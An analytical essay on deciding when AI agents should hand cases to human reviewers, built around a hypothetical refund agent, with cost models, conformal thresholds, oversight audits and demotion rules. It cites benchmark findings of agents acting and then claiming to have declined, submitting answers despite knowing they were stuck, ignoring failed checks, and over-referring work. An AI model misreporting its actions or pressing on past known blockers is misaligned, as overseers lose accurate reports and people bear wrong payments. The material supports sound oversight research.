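The agent would make 300 mistakes in 10,000 requests. Only 48 of them can be among the 8,000 requests it keeps, so the other 252, or 84%, must be among the 2,000 it refers. If it picked the 2,000 at random, it would catch a fifth of its mistakes and the shop would save nothing, because an average request costs $6.00 either way, in mistakes if the agent handles it or in time if the clerk does.

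| Requests the agent refers | Share of its mistakes among them | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $6.10 |
| A random 20% | 20% | $6.10 |
| 20%, chosen fairly well | 65% | $3.40 |
| 20%, chosen well | 84% | $2.26 |
| Only the 3% it would get wrong | 100% | $0.28 |
| 50%, including every mistake | 100% | $3.10 |
| All | 100% | $6.10 |

When the agent refers a request it would have gotten wrong, it costs the shop $6.00, while a silent error costs $200. An agent that gets only 1.5% of requests wrong but never refers any would cost $3.10 per request, more than the less accurate agent that refers well. Silent errors should therefore count more heavily against an agent than referrals.

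Clerks should decide the referred requests from scratch, because the agent would get 12.6% of them wrong, and reviewing its proposals costs more than ignoring them once its error rate exceeds 7.3%. These requests are probably harder for clerks too. If clerks err on 5% of them instead of 1%, the cost rises from $2.26 to $3.86.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. The system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let q be the chance that the agent's decision on a particular request is wrong. If the agent keeps the request, the expected loss is qL. If it refers the request, the shop pays h for the clerk and expects to lose pL through the clerk's mistakes. The agent should therefore refer when:

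q > h/L + p = 4/200 + 0.01 = 3%

The threshold falls to 1.4% for a request where a mistake would cost $1,000 and rises to 9% for one where it would cost $50. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, notes that researchers usually treat the cost of abstaining as constant, although it may vary in practice, for example when clerks are busy.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of cases it keeps, and its selective risk, the average loss on those cases. If each mistake counts as a loss of one, the refund agent has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 0.6%. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives a risk-coverage curve. For an agent that refers requests at random, the curve is flat at 3%. An agent that could identify all its own mistakes would reach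 zero risk after referring 3% of requests.

A shop might want the lowest cost, the highest coverage at a set error rate, or the lowest error rate at a set coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule, which hands over a case when its chance of error is above a cut-off. They also show that building the rule requires only a score that ranks the cases from safest to riskiest.

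The quality of that ranking determines how many requests the clerks get. According to Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, any method that lowers an error rate from μ to α must refer at least a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of requests. Lowering it from 3% to 0.6% therefore means referring at least 2.4%. The refund agent refers 20%, so most of its referrals are requests it would have decided correctly.

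### Do models stop when they should?

The simplest design lets the model decide which cases to hand over. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its unstated weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason before they answer reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, and these models often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer agents have similar trouble.

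*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other, so an agent that always refuses gets no pair right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Models were no more careful when a task would change records than when it only called for a report. They did worst when sources contradicted each other, as when a shop's order record and courier feed give different delivery dates. In 115 runs (about 2.6%), the agent carried out the action or delivered the report and then claimed to have declined. Each model had only one attempt per task, so small differences between models mean little.

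An agent can also ask for a missing fact instead of handing over the whole case. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person questions. With all the facts, four leading models solved 75–89% of tasks within three attempts, but they solved only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. Part of that drop occurs because an agent has to ask about every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and at that rate an agent would find all of four independent gaps only 14% of the time.

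OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones.

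### Noticing a problem and carrying on

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents act on a warning they have found themselves. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where one result can rule out the next analysis. For instance, if a gauge causes more than 30% of the variation in the data, an agent shouldn't use the data to study the production process. At 40 decision points, the researchers generated some data that justified continuing and some that required the agent to stop or change course, so an agent can't do well by always stopping.

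Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, took the right route in 92% of the decisions where they should have continued and 19% of those where they should not have. In 272 of the latter, the model had correctly reported the result that ruled out the next step, but it still took the wrong route in 201. In 18 of the 97 tasks, the right route was to divert to a different analysis. Each model attempted each task three times. Eleven of the 13 did not get all three attempts right on any of these 18 tasks, and the best model got all three right on two.

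The scoring is strict, so an agent fails if it runs a forbidden calculation, even if it leaves the result out of its report. When quality-control experts judged the reports on a sample of 60 decisions from 11 agents, they accepted 50% of the decisions to stop or divert and 75% of those to continue. That is a gap of 25 percentage points, down from 73 under the strict scoring. For a refund, the strict standard is right if the forbidden step is a payment, because leaving the payment out of the final message doesn't bring the money back.

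Telling agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on stop-or-divert decisions from 23% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy on decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on stop-or-divert decisions. In a smaller set of genetics tasks, three OpenAI models got 62 of 72 stop decisions right. Those tasks differed from the industrial ones in their instructions, their subject and the position of the decisions, so Peng and colleagues can't say which of these helped. The difference in results is a reason not to apply the 19% figure to other work.

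### Improving referral through the harness

Part of the failure comes from the software around the model. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) built 60 pairs of tasks. Each pair has the same request in two environments, one where the agent can complete it and one where a change makes it impossible.

| GPT-5.6 Luna with | Possible tasks completed | Impossible tasks declined | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
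| A basic harness | 68.3% | 61.7% | 48.3% |
| The same harness and an instruction to abstain | 63.3% | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| The final HERA harness | 76.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% |

The instruction produced four more correct refusals and three fewer completed tasks, so it mostly made the agent more cautious. A program built the final harness by repeatedly studying the agent's failures, revising the harness and creating new tasks aimed at the remaining weaknesses. The revisions added explicit steps, such as comparing sources and checking all constraints together before a consequential action.

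The final harness also raised the share of impossible tasks that 19 other models declined by an average of 15.3 points, though it roughly doubled the typical cost of running a model. It is less clear whether the new tasks need to keep adapting to the agent. A simpler version, which created tasks only from the first harness's failures, got both halves right in 73.3% of the 60 pairs, two more pairs than the final harness. A shop whose agent refers cases badly should therefore try a better harness before concluding that the model is at fault, but even with the final HERA harness, Luna got at least one half wrong in 30% of pairs.

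### Signals an engineer can measure

The shop's software can decide instead of the model, by calculating a risk score for each request and handing over those above a threshold.

One possible signal for handing over a case is the model's confidence, either written in its output as a figure or calculated from the probabilities it assigns to its words. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 97% of the decisions made with 97% confidence are right. Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which confidence expressed in words was also of limited use. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes letting a weak model pass work to a stronger one when its confidence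 drops, but leaves open whether current models are calibrated well enough to make this worthwhile.

Overconfident scores can still be useful if they are lower for riskier requests. But the shop can't apply Chow's 3% threshold to them directly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and reports better results with a separate threshold for each class. The shop could set one threshold for approvals and another for refusals.

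Checking whether repeated runs agree can identify cases to hand over without asking the model about itself. Suppose the shop runs the agent three times on each request and refers any request without a unanimous answer. If the agent's 3% of errors occur independently in each run, the shop refers 8.7% of requests, almost no errors remain, and the cost falls to $0.83. If the agent makes the same mistakes every time, the runs always agree, so the shop refers nothing and the cost rises to $6.30. Real agents fall between these two cases, and many of their errors repeat, as GPT-6 Astra's did on Thinkingbox.

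A second model can catch these repeated errors when it doesn't make them too. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, both models will give the same wrong answer on 1.5% of all requests, so the error rate on the requests they agree about is still above the 1.07% at which the shop could drop the review. Combining signals may not help much either. When Kotte merged several scores into one, the ranking improved only slightly and no additional systems met their error targets.

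When the reason for doubt is a recorded fact, such as a failed order lookup or two conflicting delivery dates, ordinary code may give the most dependable signal. In DMAIC-Bench, agents often reported a failed check and then ignored it. The refund agent's harness can read such a result itself and refer the request before any payment. This doesn't help with a misread photograph or a convincing lie.

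### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold from cases with known answers, so they don't need calibrated confidence. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, sets out one version, conformal risk control. The shop could apply it as follows:

1. Have clerks establish the right answer for n requests, and record the agent's decision and risk score for each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong decisions the agent would keep. Call this number k.
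3. Choose the highest threshold, which means the fewest referrals, at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the target.

The shop wants errors on at most 0.6% of the requests the agent keeps. The agent keeps 80% of requests, so the errors can make up at most 0.48% of all requests. With 1,000 labelled requests, the chosen threshold is allowed to let through up to three mistakes. With fewer than 208, even letting through no mistakes isn't enough to meet the limit, and the agent has to refer every request.

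The guarantee applies to an average, so the error rate in a particular month can still exceed the target. It also counts wrong decisions as a share of all requests, so an agent that kept only 1% of requests and got 48% of those wrong would meet the 0.48% target. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter method, Learn-then-Test, which limits the error rate among the cases the agent keeps. With that method, a shop choosing among ten thresholds would need 493 kept requests without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1.07%, compared with 279 for a single fixed threshold.

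Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled requests and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The assumption fails if the shop changes couriers or fraudsters learn which claims get through. Kotte tested thresholds set on one dataset and applied to another, in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among the kept answers was also above the target. Those changes were more abrupt than most that a shop would see, and thresholds that adjusted to feedback worked much better for gradual change.

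But feedback requires someone to find the mistakes. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring for drift and recalibrating once the drift passes a set limit. Clerks at the shop would have to keep checking a random sample of the requests the agent decided alone, because silent errors occur only in those. If a cheap model passes doubtful requests to a stronger one before they reach a clerk, the shop also has to add up the mistakes each model makes on the requests it doesn't pass on. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) warns that separate guarantees for each stage don't by themselves limit the error of the whole chain.

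### The cost of referring too much

An agent can look safe by referring almost everything. Referring half of all requests would raise the refund agent's cost from $2.26 to $3.10 per request, even if it eliminated every mistake, and many honest customers would wait longer for their money. Trinh and colleagues penalize irrelevant questions by scoring an agent on the harmonic mean of the share of gaps it finds and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores 14.5%.

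Unnecessary referrals also delay the necessary ones. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that share one person's attention, where a question that one agent could have answered itself may hold up another that needs help. An agent can reduce the delay if it keeps looking for the answer while it waits and withdraws the question if it succeeds. The paper also mentions that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. Such an adjustment is consistent with Chow's rule if a clerk's time is worth more then, but the shop would accept more silent errors during its busiest weeks.

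The shop may be able to fix the cause of a high referral rate. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that abstains has to record a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. If most of the refund agent's referrals cite missing delivery dates, repairing the courier feed will reduce referrals without letting more doubtful decisions through.

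## Which evidence should count against automation?

Once the refund agent works without review, the invented shop may get evidence about it from an audit, an angry customer, a supplier's demonstration or a chart of approvals. Evidence should count against automation only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the agent is unfit than if it is fit. By the formula in Wald's sequential test, one error in a random sample roughly doubles the odds that the agent's error rate is 1.07% rather than 0.5%. An error that reaches a manager because it makes a good story adds almost nothing, since even an agent with a 0.5% error rate makes 50 mistakes a month, and one of them will usually look absurd.

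### Evidence that deserves weight

An attempt at a forbidden action should count most, even if software blocked it. A fit agent should almost never try to open another customer's account or pay above its limit, so even one attempt is hard to attribute to chance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a financial firm's agent may do and how well tests support that claim. In its example, an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts fails if it even attempts to close a case, file a report with a regulator or contact a customer. The business should still read the log before acting on an attempt, because the agent may have been following an out-of-date policy document that allowed the action.

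Errors that persist on complete packets come next, because better data won't remove them. How much they count depends on how many packets the shop has run.

Errors that cluster where losses are largest can matter more than the overall error rate. Suppose the agent gets 0.8% of ordinary refunds wrong, losing $200 each time, and 10% of the 200 large refunds it handles each month, losing $2,000 each time. Its overall error rate is just under 1%, which is below the threshold of 1.07%, but the 20 mistakes on large refunds account for 72% of the losses. This is a reason to take only the large refunds away from the agent.

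Different decisions on identical requests are somewhat weaker evidence against automation, because clerks also disagree with one another and a vague policy can cause the same inconsistency. They count most against a plan to take back only part of the task, since no subset of requests is safe to leave with an erratic model.

### Evidence that deserves little

A good demonstration is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that gets 3% of requests wrong has a 54% chance of handling 20 in a row without a mistake, and a supplier can raise that chance by choosing which requests to show.

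The number of complaints depends on the customers as well as the agent. At a 3% error rate, the agent makes 300 wrong decisions a month. If half of them pay people who weren't owed anything, and a fifth of the customers it wrongly refuses complain, the shop receives 30 complaints for 300 mistakes. If the shop moves the complaints form to a less visible page and half as many people find it, complaints fall to 15 with no change in the agent. A sudden rise in complaints is more useful evidence than the total, and justifies an extra audit.

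Average accuracy can also be misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

The one legitimate use of a striking anecdote is to reveal a kind of mistake that nobody thought to test for. The shop should save the request as a packet and look for similar cases in a random sample before deciding anything.

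### Why approval records mislead

An approval rate measures the agent and its reviewers together, so a high rate doesn't show that the agent is reliable, even though it comes from people who saw the agent's work. Suppose the agent errs on 3% of requests and clerks catch 70% of the errors. They approve 97.9% of its proposals. Now suppose it errs on 12% and the clerks, tired of reviewing, catch only 13.6% of the errors. They approve 98.4%, a higher rate than before, although the agent makes four times as many mistakes.

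Reviewers do stop checking the work of automated systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of studies of people working with such systems, found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias also leads people to miss problems the system fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions prevent this bias. Teams are susceptible too, so adding a second approver may help less than expected.

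The 13.6% in the example comes from a study of people approving an agent's commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who did coding work while an outside firm replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with that classifier. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people working on real projects may do better.

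Actual users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The gap may mean that people concentrate better on a few substantial decisions than on many small ones, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read the log of an agent operating a computer missed small but consequential errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar result for 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic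 checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes the overall approval rate from the rate of approval without changes. A reviewer may approve every database query, but only after correcting its date range. The approval rate is then 100%, although the agent would have repeated the mistake every time if it had run alone. Leaving out proposals that people rejected or allowed to expire also makes the agent look more reliable than it is. Jarmak recommends comparing approvals with what happened afterwards. If unmodified approvals and reversals both rise, the agent should not get more authority.

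### Testing the reviewers

To test whether its clerks still check proposals, the shop can put some that it knows are wrong into the queue, count how many the clerks catch, and block the rest before any money moves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such tests, along with replays of past near misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the whole chain by the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and people, and by the time from the agent's action to the repair.

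Knowing the catch rate also makes it possible to estimate the agent's error rate from the approval record. If clerks reject 1.6% of proposals and catch 13.6% of planted errors, the agent's true error rate is about 1.6/13.6, or 12%. This assumes that clerks rarely reject correct proposals and that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. The estimate also requires a fair number of planted errors. If clerks catch 14 of 20, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 46% to 88%, and if they catch 70 of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 79%.

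Between tests, the shop can record how long each approval takes and how often clerks edit or reject a proposal. If these records show that clerks approve proposals reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as one that works without approval, even if its settings require a clerk to approve each refund. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns show a careful review. An experienced clerk may review a proposal quickly, and a long delay may only mean that the clerk was away. They also want protection for staff, since an employer could use these records to punish people.

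Other remedies change the reviewer's work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests capping each reviewer's load, and adding staff or running fewer agents when the queue exceeds the cap. Jarmak cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which steps that forced people to think before accepting an answer reduced over-reliance but did not end it. Participants rated the most effective steps worst. In the shop, such a step might require the clerk to decide a large claim before seeing the agent's proposal.

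Reviewers also need the power to stop an action. Jarmak built an approval queue for an agent and later found that some scripts bypassed it when a required component was missing. The shop should have clerks reject a few test refunds and confirm that the payment tool does not issue them.

### Published rules for demotion

A demotion rule reduces a model's authority when a condition set in advance is met. Without one, people who have invested in the model can find an excuse for every bad week.

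Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, base their rule on how often people correct the agent. For a window W of consecutive outputs on one skill, the correction rate is:

ρ(W) = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in W

The system automatically demotes the skill when either the correction rate or the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar requests exceeds a set limit. To promote the skill, a person must authorise it, and the correction rate must be low and lower than it was three windows earlier.

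Weber and Taneja's rule is weakest once the agent is autonomous. A person then deals only with exceptions, so the correction rate can fall simply because nobody is checking the other outputs. They recognise that a low rate may mean inattentive reviewers and recommend planted checks, but an autonomous agent needs random audits as well. Their promotion formula, as written, also never advances a skill with no corrections in either window, because its rate can't improve. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model as the judge, and did not test demotion.

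*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes five levels of authority for coding agents. An agent would lose a level automatically when replayed test runs or live results cross a limit. One measure is the share of coding episodes in which the agent finishes without any check after its last edit. In 45 sessions by one developer, that share was an estimated 23.4% (95% interval, 17.1% to 35.7%). Replay would suit the shop, which already keeps its packets for retesting. But the software to enforce these levels does not exist yet, and the prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed.

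Hsu and colleagues set minimum results before the test runs begin. If the agent misses one of them, it can't have a valid profile, however good its average is. Unless someone renews it, a profile also lapses after a set period, one month in their examples, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. Their paper is a working draft, and they call for trials on real deployments.

Jarmak proposes that an agent earn authority separately for each kind of action, since hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that it can safely replace passwords and keys. Some irreversible actions would always need approval. The monograph discusses a practitioner's rule that promotes an agent once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the figure. That rule would be far too lax for the refund agent, because at a 3% error rate, clerks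 who caught every mistake would still approve 97% of its proposals unchanged.

All four schemes are proposals, and none of them reports a live trial in which a demotion rule caught a failing agent.

### An alarm for the refund agent

The shop can at least calculate how a rule of its own would behave. Each week, clerks review a random 200 of the roughly 2,300 refund requests the agent decided alone. If they find six or more errors, the agent goes back to supervised work. At a true error rate of 1%, the audit gives a false alarm about once in 60 weeks. At 3%, each audit has a 56% chance of finding at least six errors, so the rule takes 1.8 weeks on average to return the agent to supervised work. By then the agent has made about 125 wrong decisions.

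| Errors in 200 that trigger demotion | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Average delay at 2% | Average delay at 3% | Wrong decisions by then, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Once in 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 95 |
| 6 | Once in 62 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 125 |
| 8 | Once in 19 years | 20 weeks | 3.9 weeks | 270 |

If clerks audit about 30 decisions a day, they can demote the agent as soon as the week's error count reaches six, without waiting for the week to end. False alarms stay just as rare, because any week that reaches six errors early would also have ended with at least six. If a fault spoiled 30% of decisions, the clerks would find the sixth error after about 20 audits, in less than a day. With a single audit at the end of the week, the agent would make almost 700 wrong decisions before they demoted it.

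The alarm's reliability depends on how accurate the auditors are. If they catch 70% of errors, the alarm takes about four weeks to react to a 3% error rate, and the agent makes about 280 wrong decisions in that time. Auditors can also mistake correct decisions for errors. If a single auditor wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions and the true error rate is 1%, the alarm goes off about every five weeks, so a second person should recheck each apparent error.

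### Drift and shadow runs

An alarm shows that results have got worse, but not why. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of drift, meaning a change in conditions or performance over time: the agent has got worse, the experts have changed how they work, or the standard for judging the output has changed. In the shop, the requests or the data may also have changed.

Saved packets help to tell these causes apart. If the agent now decides the old packets differently, the model or its instructions have probably changed. If the agent's decisions are the same but clerks who judge the old packets afresh reach different verdicts, the shop's standard has changed. If the agent and the clerks both decide as they did before, the cause is more likely to be in the new requests or their accompanying data, such as a new kind of fraud or a new courier code.

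Averages can hide drift. In the pilot by Weber and Taneja, requests on an unfamiliar topic lowered the average quality score only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. The shop should therefore count errors separately for each task class. A rule that restarts its count every week can also miss slow drift. A running total carried over from week to week, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, usually detects a small, lasting rise in errors sooner for the same rate of false alarms.

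In a shadow run, the model decides live requests but its decisions have no effect. A clerk decides the same requests without seeing the model's answers, and the shop compares the two sets of decisions. The early stages in Weber and Taneja's scheme are similar, since the agent first only observes people at work and then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full. A shadow run guards better against complacency, because a clerk who never sees the model's answer can't rubber-stamp it. A shadow run costs the shop $4.10 per request, compared with $1.60 for ordinary review, so it is better suited to a sample of requests than to all of them. The shop could use it to test a new model version or to decide whether to restore a demoted agent's authority.

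A shadow run can't show everything. If the agent would have asked for a photograph but the clerk simply paid, nobody learns what the photograph would have shown. Fraudsters also have no reason to adapt to a model that pays nobody. And some of the disagreements will be the clerk's mistakes, as happens whenever a single clerk's decisions serve as the answer key.

### Should demotion need less proof than promotion?

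Weber and Taneja let the system demote an agent automatically but require both evidence and a person's permission to promote it. The invented shop's costs support making demotion easier than promotion. At a 3% error rate, a week without review costs about $6,200 more than a week with it. At 1%, a week of unnecessary review costs about $230. Demotion to supervised work is also easy to reverse, while the money from a wrong refund may never be recovered.

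With a six-error trigger, the shop would need stronger evidence, not weaker, to demote an agent than to promote one. It required 95% confidence for promotion, but an agent exactly at the 1.07% threshold would reach six errors in only about 2% of weeks. A five-error trigger seems better here. It would catch the same agent in 6.5% of weeks and would demote an agent with a 0.5% error rate only about once in five years.

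A trigger of five would also demote an agent with a 1% error rate about every 19 weeks, but the shop would lose little, because such an agent isn't worth running unsupervised. At that error rate, dropping the review saves only ten cents per request, while the weekly audit costs $800 if one clerk judges each case, or about 35 cents per request. At 0.5%, dropping the review saves 80 cents per request, so the shop is still 45 cents ahead after paying for the audit.

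An agent shouldn't lose its authority on too little evidence. An agent that loses and regains its authority every few weeks gives clerks an unpredictable workload, and people who see many false alarms start to ignore them. Weber and Taneja use a rate over many outputs so that ordinary noise doesn't cause such swings. But a single attempt at a forbidden payment justifies suspending the agent's payments until someone has read the log.

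Demotion also helps only if reviewers catch enough of the agent's errors. If clerks caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, supervising an agent with a 3% error rate would cost more than letting it run alone. The shop should then have clerks decide the requests from scratch until it has fixed the review.

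## What does adding instructions do to a model's reliability?

When an audit at the invented shop finds a wrong refund, the easiest response is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "check for an earlier refund before paying". This takes a minute and has no obvious downside, so the list of instructions tends to grow. But the model may not obey the new instruction, and it still has to follow all the older ones. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such standing instructions and found contradictory claims about what they achieve. Experiments that count broken rules give clearer evidence.

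### Simple rules in large numbers

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing every word on a list. Each word counted as one instruction, and software checked for the exact word. The lists in their test, IFScale, ranged from 10 to 500 words, with five attempts at each length. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early.

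As the lists grew, the models mostly failed by leaving words out. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for each one it altered (writing "accountable" instead of "accountability", for example). A report can contain almost any set of words, so the rules rarely conflict and IFScale isolates omission fairly well. But its score is lenient, because a report with 495 of the 500 words scores 99% despite breaking five rules.

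Newer models do far better. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a rerun in May 2026 found that current models included all 500 required words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 apart from one dip, though 1% of 5,000 is still 50 missing words. There were also new failures, as certain combinations of harmless words triggered a safety filter in Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, and its GPT-5.5 results come from only 92 calls, but the improvement is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

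### Rules that conflict

Compliance falls much sooner with other kinds of rules. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, gave open models between two and ten rules about the length, format and wording of an answer. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of them, followed 88% of the rules when given two and 66% when given ten. They had excluded outright contradictions but suspected "soft conflicts", pairs of rules that are hard to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating a word.

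To measure conflict between rules, Elder and colleagues gave Llama two rules at a time and counted the answers that broke at least one. They added up the counts for all the pairs in a set and divided by the number of rules. This conflict score rose from 0.24 for sets of two rules to 2.03 for sets of ten. They consider conflict an important reason for the fall in compliance.

However, nearly all of the rise occurs because each rule in a set of ten has nine partners instead of one. The score per pair is about 0.23 at every size. If a model follows each of two rules 88% of the time and its failures are independent, it breaks at least one of them in 1 − 0.88² ≈ 23% of answers. The score may therefore mostly measure how hard the individual rules are.

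In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) added up to 20 rules, drawn at random from a pool of 22, to requests for advice. To separate conflict between rules from the difficulty of each rule, they compared how often a model followed both rules in a pair with the rate they would expect from each rule alone.

| Model | Rules followed, 1 rule | Rules followed, 5 rules | Rules followed, 20 rules |
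|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 20% |

Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are logically impossible to follow, such as writing at most 50 words and at least 150. Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% of the other pairs fail significantly more often than expected from the rates for the individual instructions, though that figure is slightly above their own 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. For one such pair, the model had to write exactly five bullet points and include a section on assumptions, and it never did both, although doing so is possible.

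A single choice can break several rules. When GPT-5-mini had eight rules to follow, it followed the one that required JSON, a strict data format, and this made four others impossible to follow, but nothing in the output indicated an error.

The figures for 20 rules partly reflect this design. A random set of 20 from a pool of 22 contains about 12 of the 15 impossible pairs on average, so even a perfect model would break some rules. Anand and Chattaraj left the impossible pairs in because nobody screens real prompts for them either. In the shop, one employee might write "refund damaged goods immediately" and another "never refund damaged goods until a photograph has arrived". The model then follows one of the two rules, and it may not follow the same one every time.

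### More rules without conflict

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, uses rules that can't conflict. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, but could handle only 18 or 19 at that accuracy when every word in the text needed replacing. The model therefore makes more mistakes as rules accumulate, even if they are compatible, and its accuracy also depends on how often the rules apply.

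Even with 95% accuracy on each rule, only 15% of texts would be free of mistakes if each of 37 rules applied once and the errors were independent.

### Twenty rules at 99%

Suppose the refund agent has 20 rules and follows each one in 99% of runs. If its failures are independent, the share of runs in which it follows all 20 is:

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

If the agent handled 10,000 requests a month, it would break at least one rule on about 1,800 of them. Many violations might involve only a message's tone, but some would involve money.

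The failures are probably not independent, because conflicting rules tend to fail in separate runs and one bad choice can break several rules at once. If the agent follows each of the 20 rules in 99% of runs, independent failures would mean it follows all of them in about 82% of runs. That figure drops only to 80% if no two failures occur in the same run, and rises to 99% if all the failures occur in the same runs.

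It matters more whether the model follows every rule 99% of the time. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested GPT-4o on one rule at a time. It always supplied a title when asked, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time and used a particular character the right number of times in only 62% of cases. If the model followed one of the shop's 20 rules 62% of the time and the other 19 still 99% of the time, the share of runs that followed all 20 would fall from 82% to 51%.

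The 99% may also come from testing each rule alone, and it may not last once the model has 19 others to follow. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with one to 12 rules that were possible to satisfy together. Failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of rules, so conflict explains little of the decline in this test. But the average success rate on each rule still fell as the number of rules, k, rose:

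72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

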